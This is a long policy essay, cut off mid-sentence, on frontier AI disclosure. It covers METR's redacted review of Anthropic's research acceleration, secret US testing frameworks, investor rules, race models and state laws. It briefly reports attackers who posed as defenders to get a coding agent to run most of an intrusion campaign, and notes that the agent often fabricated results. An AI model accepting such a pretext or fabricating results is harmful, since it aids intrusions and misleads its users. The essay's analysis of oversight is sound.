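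Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believed that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

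The most dramatic numbers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where employees voted by emoji. On average, they reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into answering.

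Even if the 12 were accurate, the company would not be improving its models 12 times as fast. Researchers also wait for training runs and experiments, which take as long as before. If f is the share of a project's time that people's own work used to take up, and AI makes only that part 12 times faster, then

speed-up of the project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

With f at 55 per cent, the project goes about twice as fast. Even if AI made people's work instantaneous, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45 per cent of the time would remain. This is a simplification, since researchers can change what they work on, but it shows how the polls and METR's estimate could both be right.

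METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, although researchers described early signs that it might. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

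### The terms of redaction

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

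METR published a table of the important evidence, including what it could not discuss, to show where the gaps were. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table shows, for instance, that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but not what the estimates were. METR also found some redactions hard to explain clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

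The table still shows readers that the evidence exists, that an outsider examined it, and that it affected the conclusions. In Ronald Dye's model, doubt about whether results exist protects silent companies, and the table removes that doubt.

METR had seen confidential versions of Anthropic's documents before. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to sabotage anything important for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again shared an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent argument for Claude Opus 4.6.

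Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the contrast does not prove that Anthropic removed too much in November, because an account of what makes a company's research fast is closer to its trade secrets than an account of how it supervises its agents.

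### What readers can check

METR published a chart of the index scores, so readers can test how it drew its trend lines. Two days later, the LessWrong user dprkay used Claude to redraw the chart with different lines and with none (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR had argued that a single jump, when Anthropic developed Mythos, could not explain the pattern. According to dprkay, the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's.

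Outsiders can redraw the trend line through the published scores, but they cannot recalculate the scores. Most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted about equally well, so the scores alone don't show whether progress barely sped up or became nearly three times as fast. METR must have relied partly on other evidence when it settled on a factor of about two.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much that other evidence adds. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the part of the argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The redacted evidence could have persuaded METR without being conclusive.

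METR's change of mind counts slightly in favour of its judgement. It had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress has depended heavily on more computing power. It may therefore have been less likely to read ambiguous evidence as confirming a doubling than evaluators who had expected one. However, readers cannot tell which piece of evidence convinced METR.

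Outsiders can also reason from figures Anthropic has published about itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

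A standard economic model illustrates why they might. Let research output depend on the amount of code and on everything else a researcher does:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output doubles when a is one-third, rises by about half when a is one-fifth, and nearly triples when a is one-half. The figure that Anthropic published tells readers nothing about a, and lines of code written with AI may be more verbose than those written by hand. Output per researcher is also a different quantity from the speed at which models improve, for the same reason that the Slack polls are.

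On 20 November METR followed up with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives evidence from METR's own tests of public models. Other researchers can challenge these results by testing the same models, which they cannot do with the redacted results. But tests of public models cannot show how fast research is moving inside the company.

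### The August report in two versions

Anthropic had already given the public its own account of the acceleration in a 186-page risk report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering February to July. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further improvement.

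METR had criticised the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a key field.

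Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa quotes the public wording as "but not yet by a factor of 2" and compares it with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

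METR then calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was true of that indicator, by a margin of 0.03, but a reader who knew only that the factor was significantly above one and below two might reasonably have guessed 1.5. The public wording also seemed to rule out a factor above two, which the private version did not. If Anthropic's central estimate were 1.9 and its uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the real factor exceeded two would be more than one in three. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance without making it negligible.

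Confidentiality does not explain this difference well. A rival would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly two" than from "not yet two", but a policymaker would have had a noticeably better idea of how close Anthropic was to the level it was measuring itself against. The private text does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and cautious drafters may have preferred a statement they could defend. Still, Anthropic clearly gave readers an accurate sentence and withheld the doubts that would have changed how they understood it.

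In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had praised the public version for revealing alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose, provided that it was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's comparison partly answers whether it was, for one section. There, Anthropic had made the acceleration look smaller and more certain than the private version did, but it had not hidden a catastrophe.

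METR's November estimate describes Anthropic in October, after the company had finished training more models. The factor could have been lower in July and reached two by October, so the estimate can't be assumed to hold for August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

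These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But a company that is slow to recognise it has crossed a warning threshold loses some of the time the warning was meant to give it. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further in November. From her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

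### Anthropic's defence and the replies

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check.

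McCandlish gave two reasons for not disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up. The information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said the company was still assessing the arguments on each side.

The roadmap argument is serious. If a particular training method accounts for much of the acceleration, describing it could help every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards. Even a broad estimate of algorithmic progress might show rivals which kind of research pays off. But Anthropic had already accepted some of this danger by letting METR announce that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling and that no serious bottleneck was in sight. That announcement would encourage a competitor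 deciding whether to invest in automated research.

Either reason could also explain the same deletions, so readers cannot tell how many passages Anthropic removed for safety and how many to protect its business. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. In October, Anthropic had said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted independent evaluators to share both evidence and reasoned conclusions. McCandlish stressed that the acceleration study had begun earlier and was separate from that arrangement, but readers got much more of the study's conclusions than of its evidence.

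Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish a finding it could have kept private. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and a doubling in the pace of progress may appeal to investors as much as it worries regulators.

Brinsa objects that outsiders see too little of the evidence and see it too late. Anthropic knew in August that its research might have more than doubled in speed, and the public learned of this 12 weeks later. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight can only happen during that kind of delay.

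Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want to see METR's full report. If they kept it confidential, they could question METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's rivals the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

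McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would share its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic said clearly where it stood on the policy's thresholds, it would reveal little about its training methods, and readers could compare its judgement with Cotra's. But Anthropic would again choose which evidence to publish, this time without an outside evaluator to point out what was missing.

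## What governments, investors, rivals and attackers can learn

A competitor could use the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report to speed up its own research, and a legislator could use it to decide whether to limit the pace of such research. What a company should disclose therefore depends partly on who will read it. Some readers can ask for private access, most have only the published documents, and a few may try to steal the model.

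### Governments as testers

A government can ask for the model as well as the documents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the United States has a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

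*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3 that the two bodies published on 23 July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. In a simulated corporate network, K3 completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed American models succeeded six or seven times. Ten attempts is a very small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed once or not at all about 15 per cent of the time. But the comparison gave both governments a rough idea of how far downloadable models were behind closed ones. Ordinary customers could not have run the same test, because the testers used the American models with their safeguards disabled.

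In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for early access to their most capable models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the signed version gives the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier plan.

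The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the developer selects these partners with the government. Trump ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence. According to Mondaq, participation could still be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

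The order covers models that meet a benchmark the government will develop and classify. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, developers can ask officials whether an unfinished model meets it, and officials must protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of what companies share. A developer can therefore give the government evidence that it would not show a competitor. In Verrecchia's model, companies stay silent because of the cost of disclosure, which these protections reduce.

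Some companies cooperated before the testing framework was ready. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review. The public knows about these reviews because the companies mentioned them, but according to CBS News, neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place.

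### The confidential framework

The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the document was still changing.

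Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions and the pass mark. Attackers could use them to learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and a developer that knew the pass mark could tune its model to score just below it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

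Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* for withholding anything that could help someone mount an attack, but publishing the evaluation criteria and the definition of a covered model. If the criteria are secret, he argues, a favourable result may look like cronyism and an unfavourable one like punishment. He also asks whether a company would still be liable for a false safety claim if the government had approved the model.

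His proposal is harder to carry out than it sounds, because the order covers models that meet the classified benchmark. Officials could still publish the kinds of ability they test, the steps in a review and how a company can challenge the result, without revealing the test questions or the pass mark.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any legislation, which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The claim about companies goes further than the order does, since a developer can legally refuse to take part. The claim about customers is stronger, because officials help to choose the trusted partners.

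Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement that month. On 30 October, however, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government supplied in their place:

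| Records | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged communications |
| A draft executive order from May 2026 | 7 pages | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

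The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of the trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege. As of early November, the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's arguments.

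The index reveals a little, as METR's table of redacted evidence did. It shows that officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework, and that the only record the government cited on the programme's legal authority was the draft order from May.

### What a government can do with the answer

Access is of limited use to a government without people who can interpret the results. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement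 will bring the centre more money and influence. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had carried out the June order, lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

CAISSI still issues guidance, and on 16 October it and two security agencies asked developers to report incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the request includes near-misses and is aimed particularly at unreleased models. A government could learn things from those reports that a test before release would miss, such as what a model did during training, but companies decide whether to send them.

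In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An allied government may therefore know a great deal about an American model and still be unable to count on using it.

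The reported trigger was the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had publicised in April with Mythos Preview. Other developers may conclude that they can lose their foreign customers by announcing a dangerous ability. The rule in the earlier example, which applies only to developers with a published score of 70 or above, gives them a similar reason not to publish. Confidential testing helps only if a bad result does the company less harm when it stays private than when it is published.

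Governments may also need to know about some models before developers are ready to release them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a government may never be able to prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

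Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on a proposed international agreement to prohibit the largest training runs. Readers can reject that agreement and still accept his point that thirty days before release may be enough time to repair software or warn hospitals, but is too late to decide whether to build the model.

### Investors

Investors have to decide what a company is worth, which depends on its next model as well as the ones on sale. In the United States, listed companies publish annual reports and must also report certain important events on Form 8-K within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,856 such filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025.

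The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify the tone of every filing with enough text. It labelled 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, so about two-thirds were positive. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and few mentioned safety. Investors who rely on these forms will read mostly good news. The researchers did not compare them with filings on other subjects, so companies may be just as upbeat about those.

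They will also read very little from the most important frontier AI companies. Over almost three years, Amazon made 14 of the filings, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet, Google's parent, 9. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not have to file, although OpenAI's announcements moved the share prices of listed companies it did business with, such as the chipmaker AMD.

Strauss and colleagues propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, copy its 2023 rule on cyberattacks for AI. A company would file an 8-K when an AI failure had a significant effect on its business, for example when a model mispriced loans or a supplier cut off a model that the company's product needed. Its annual report would include a new section on how it manages AI, who is responsible and which outside suppliers it depends on. The regulator would first publish guidance on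 what counts as significant.

The researchers also want to make it harder for very large companies to stay private. A company once had to start reporting when it reached 500 shareholders. In 2012 Congress raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet tests of income or wealth. Employees paid in shares do not count, and an investment vehicle with many backers counts as one shareholder. The researchers would count the backers individually, include more employees and require a company to register once it had raised, for instance, $1 billion privately.

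Under the plan, investors would learn more about failures than about hidden capabilities. The trigger for disclosure is deliberately *materiality*, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, rather than "abstract" capability. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose an unreleased model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone do $100 billion of damage, and the company would have to pay for $5 billion of it. The expected loss is $100 million to society but $5 million to the company. A company worth hundreds of billions could reasonably treat $5 million as immaterial. Investors and the public would both want to know about a likely disaster that would ruin the company, but a less likely one could matter greatly to the public and very little to shareholders.

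A public share sale, such as the one Anthropic was planning in November 2026, brings stricter duties. The company must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting the offer to investors. Shareholders can sue if the prospectus omits a required fact or a fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. No standard disclosure item requires the company to list unreleased models or their test scores. But a company would take a legal risk if it promoted its research pipeline in the prospectus and left out a serious problem with the main model in it.

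The duty to disclose is weaker outside a prospectus. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the central ban on misleading statements to investors, though a half-truth can. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The claim was accurate but omitted the company's private doubts. If it appeared in a prospectus, shareholders could argue that investors needed to know about those doubts to understand it. Shareholders can also object when a company warns that something "could" happen after it already has.

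Large private investors sometimes learn more than small shareholders, who get only the public documents. Someone investing billions can ask for a confidential briefing before signing. A cloud company that is also a shareholder, as Amazon is in Anthropic, may see how much computing power its partner is buying.

### Rivals

Learning that a result is possible tells a rival developer that the work may pay off, which helps it decide what research to pursue and how quickly. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and did not explain the training in detail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on several of the same tests, and described how it was trained. Withholding the method therefore gave OpenAI only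 a short lead, though the four months do not measure how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement, because it may already have been working on the idea.

Learning how a company achieved a result can save a rival months of failed experiments and a lot of computing power. McCandlish was referring to this information when he warned of a roadmap for others. Rivals also get it by hiring each other's researchers, and they can query a released model many thousands of times and train their own on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Leaving the method out of a system card delays rivals, but a company's former staff may shorten the delay.

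Some published facts help rivals very little. A company could report that its model failed to copy itself to another computer in 50 attempts without revealing anything about how it trained the model. When a company withholds a passage because it might help competitors, its reason is more convincing if it can name the competitors and say what they would do differently after reading it.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

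Knowledge of a rival's progress can be dangerous even if it contains no technical secrets. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each has an ability, c, which chance determines. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

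c − s

The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, and call the gap between them g. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − g, and would then expect to score about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader can hold its position only if overtaking is no better than losing:

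s − g ≤ (1 − e)s, so s ≤ g/e

The leader therefore chooses s = g/e, or full safety if g is larger than e. When the teams are close, the leader has to take large risks to stay in front.

Suppose each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and e is 1. If each team knows only its own ability, in equilibrium each chooses s = c/2. A leader with an ability of 1.5 then chooses 0.75 and runs a 25 per cent risk of disaster, whatever its rival's ability. If both abilities become public and the rival's is 1.4, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the rival's is 0.1, the leader can be completely safe and the risk falls to zero.

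Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risks are:

| What the teams know | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 0% |
| Their own ability only | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

Teams that know nothing choose full safety here because reducing it gains them too little. If one team lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent, but its chance of winning safely would fall to 49 per cent.

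Real companies know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant comparison is between the lower two rows, and either can have the higher risk. For example, if abilities range only from 0 to 1 and e is one-half, making abilities public lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Publishing capabilities therefore does not always increase risk, even in this model.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that a leader that learns its rivals are far behind can slow down, while competitors that learn they are close take less care. Disclosure should therefore reduce risk when companies wrongly believe a race is close, and increase it when they wrongly believe they are safely ahead.

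The frontier developers of 2026 may be in the second situation, since several sell models with similar scores. They already know this from the public models, so another accurate score would often change little. News about an unreleased model could change more. A rival that learned from METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before might decide it no longer had time for a long safety test.

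Both papers simplify the race. In Armstrong and his colleagues' version there is one winner and one decision, safety always slows a team down, and the teams cannot make agreements. In reality several companies can profit at once, and a careless company can lose customers after an accident. The teams also learn only about abilities. If companies could check their rivals' safety efforts, each might be willing to do more if the others did too. A duty to disclose safeguards could therefore reduce the risk even in a close race where disclosing capabilities would raise it.

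### Attackers

Attackers choosing tools and targets benefit most from knowing where a system is weak. They can immediately use a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, or an unpatched flaw in a browser. The general finding that AI can discover such flaws is much less useful to them, because they still have to find one.

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the people who can repair it and publish the details after the repair. Anthropic did something similar on a large scale when it gave Mythos Preview to the organisations that maintain critical software. Repairs carry risks too. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then attack anyone who has not updated. Hindustan Times also reports that repairs to flaws found by AI caused a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in the autumn.

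Companies can publish a good deal about attacks without explaining how to repeat them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers presented the work to the model as defensive security, and it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The disclosure gave other attackers a pretext they could copy, but most of the tools were already publicly available. Defenders learned that the attackers had relied on familiar weaknesses, and that the model often fabricated results, which people then had to check.

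The value of secrecy also depends on who can use the model. The American and British testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who downloaded the model could quickly discover this, so withholding the finding would mainly have left defenders less prepared. With a closed model, only the developer and a few testers may know about a similar weakness, and the developer can fix it before the testers publish.

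Thieves can also learn from an announcement what is worth stealing. If a company says it has an unreleased model that can break into most computer systems, a hostile government has a good reason to target the company's staff and servers. The company could reduce that danger by securing the model's weights before announcing it, but it would have to secure them even if it announced nothing, because a capable intelligence service may still hear about the model.

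### Employees and the public

Members of the public decide how to vote, what to study and which companies to trust with their data. They can make inferences from what companies do as well as from what they publish. If a developer starts advertising many jobs for biosecurity specialists, it may expect its models to become more dangerous in biology. A high price may mean that a model is expensive to run, or just that customers will pay it. OpenAI's decision to close its video generator was a better clue, because the company said it needed the chips for an unreleased model.

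These clues suggest that something is happening inside a company but seldom reveal what a model can do. Leaks can be more precise, but the leaker chooses which passage to release, and readers usually cannot see the rest of the document.

Employees see much more than the public and have begun to speak out. CBS News reports that more than 1,000 staff of AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Such statements are good evidence of what some well-informed people think, but the public cannot tell from them whether a particular result alarmed those people or whether they have held the same view for years.

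The government often gives the public a conclusion without the evidence for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A bank's security staff would want to know whether there could still be a limited threat now or a widespread one later. At the same meeting, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones CNA lists would not require the auditors to publish their findings.

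Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects that officials increasingly treat AI model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. In Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, he argues that their decisions have large consequences for the public and that the government should explain them. Some decisions would be hard to explain without revealing a weakness, but officials could at least say which models they tested, which dangers they tested for and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

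Employees who want to reveal more than an opinion face confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. US law makes some exceptions. Under SEC rules, companies, including private ones, can't stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

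Both exceptions cover suspected lawbreaking. An engineer who believed that her company had lied to investors about a model could go to the SEC. If she believed that the company had told nobody about a dangerous model but had broken no law by keeping quiet, neither exception would clearly protect her. Some newer state laws on frontier AI protect staff who report certain dangers as well as violations.

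## What the disclosure laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents, send regulators confidential summaries and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. The European Union has separate rules, which its regulator has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. US federal law has no general equivalent.

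Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

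### Which companies and which risks

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one, even if it never finishes or releases it. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

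The count includes computing that the developer spends on improving a model after its first training run. Engineers often estimate the computing for that first run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10^25 on further training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws would apply.

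Outsiders can't do this calculation for a model like GPT-4, whose developer kept the figures private, and none of the three laws requires a developer to publish them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it.

The laws deal only with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its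 developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The laws also do not cover information that a model provides if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, reduces the danger, secures the weights of unreleased models, and handles the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight.

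The company chooses the thresholds and tests in its framework, but the state can fine it for not following them. This partly answers the worry that a duty to publish results would discourage testing, since the company has to run any test it promised in the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken a commitment, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

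Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

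The act would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. It says a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if the developer calls the release a preview. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have broken the law by publishing its model card three weeks late. Whether GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as OpenAI claimed, would have depended on how much computing went into the model, not on whether other OpenAI models scored higher.

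Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was for repairing software, which looks more like use than development or evaluation, so the duty to publish probably applied.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

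### Incidents, redactions and false statements

Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

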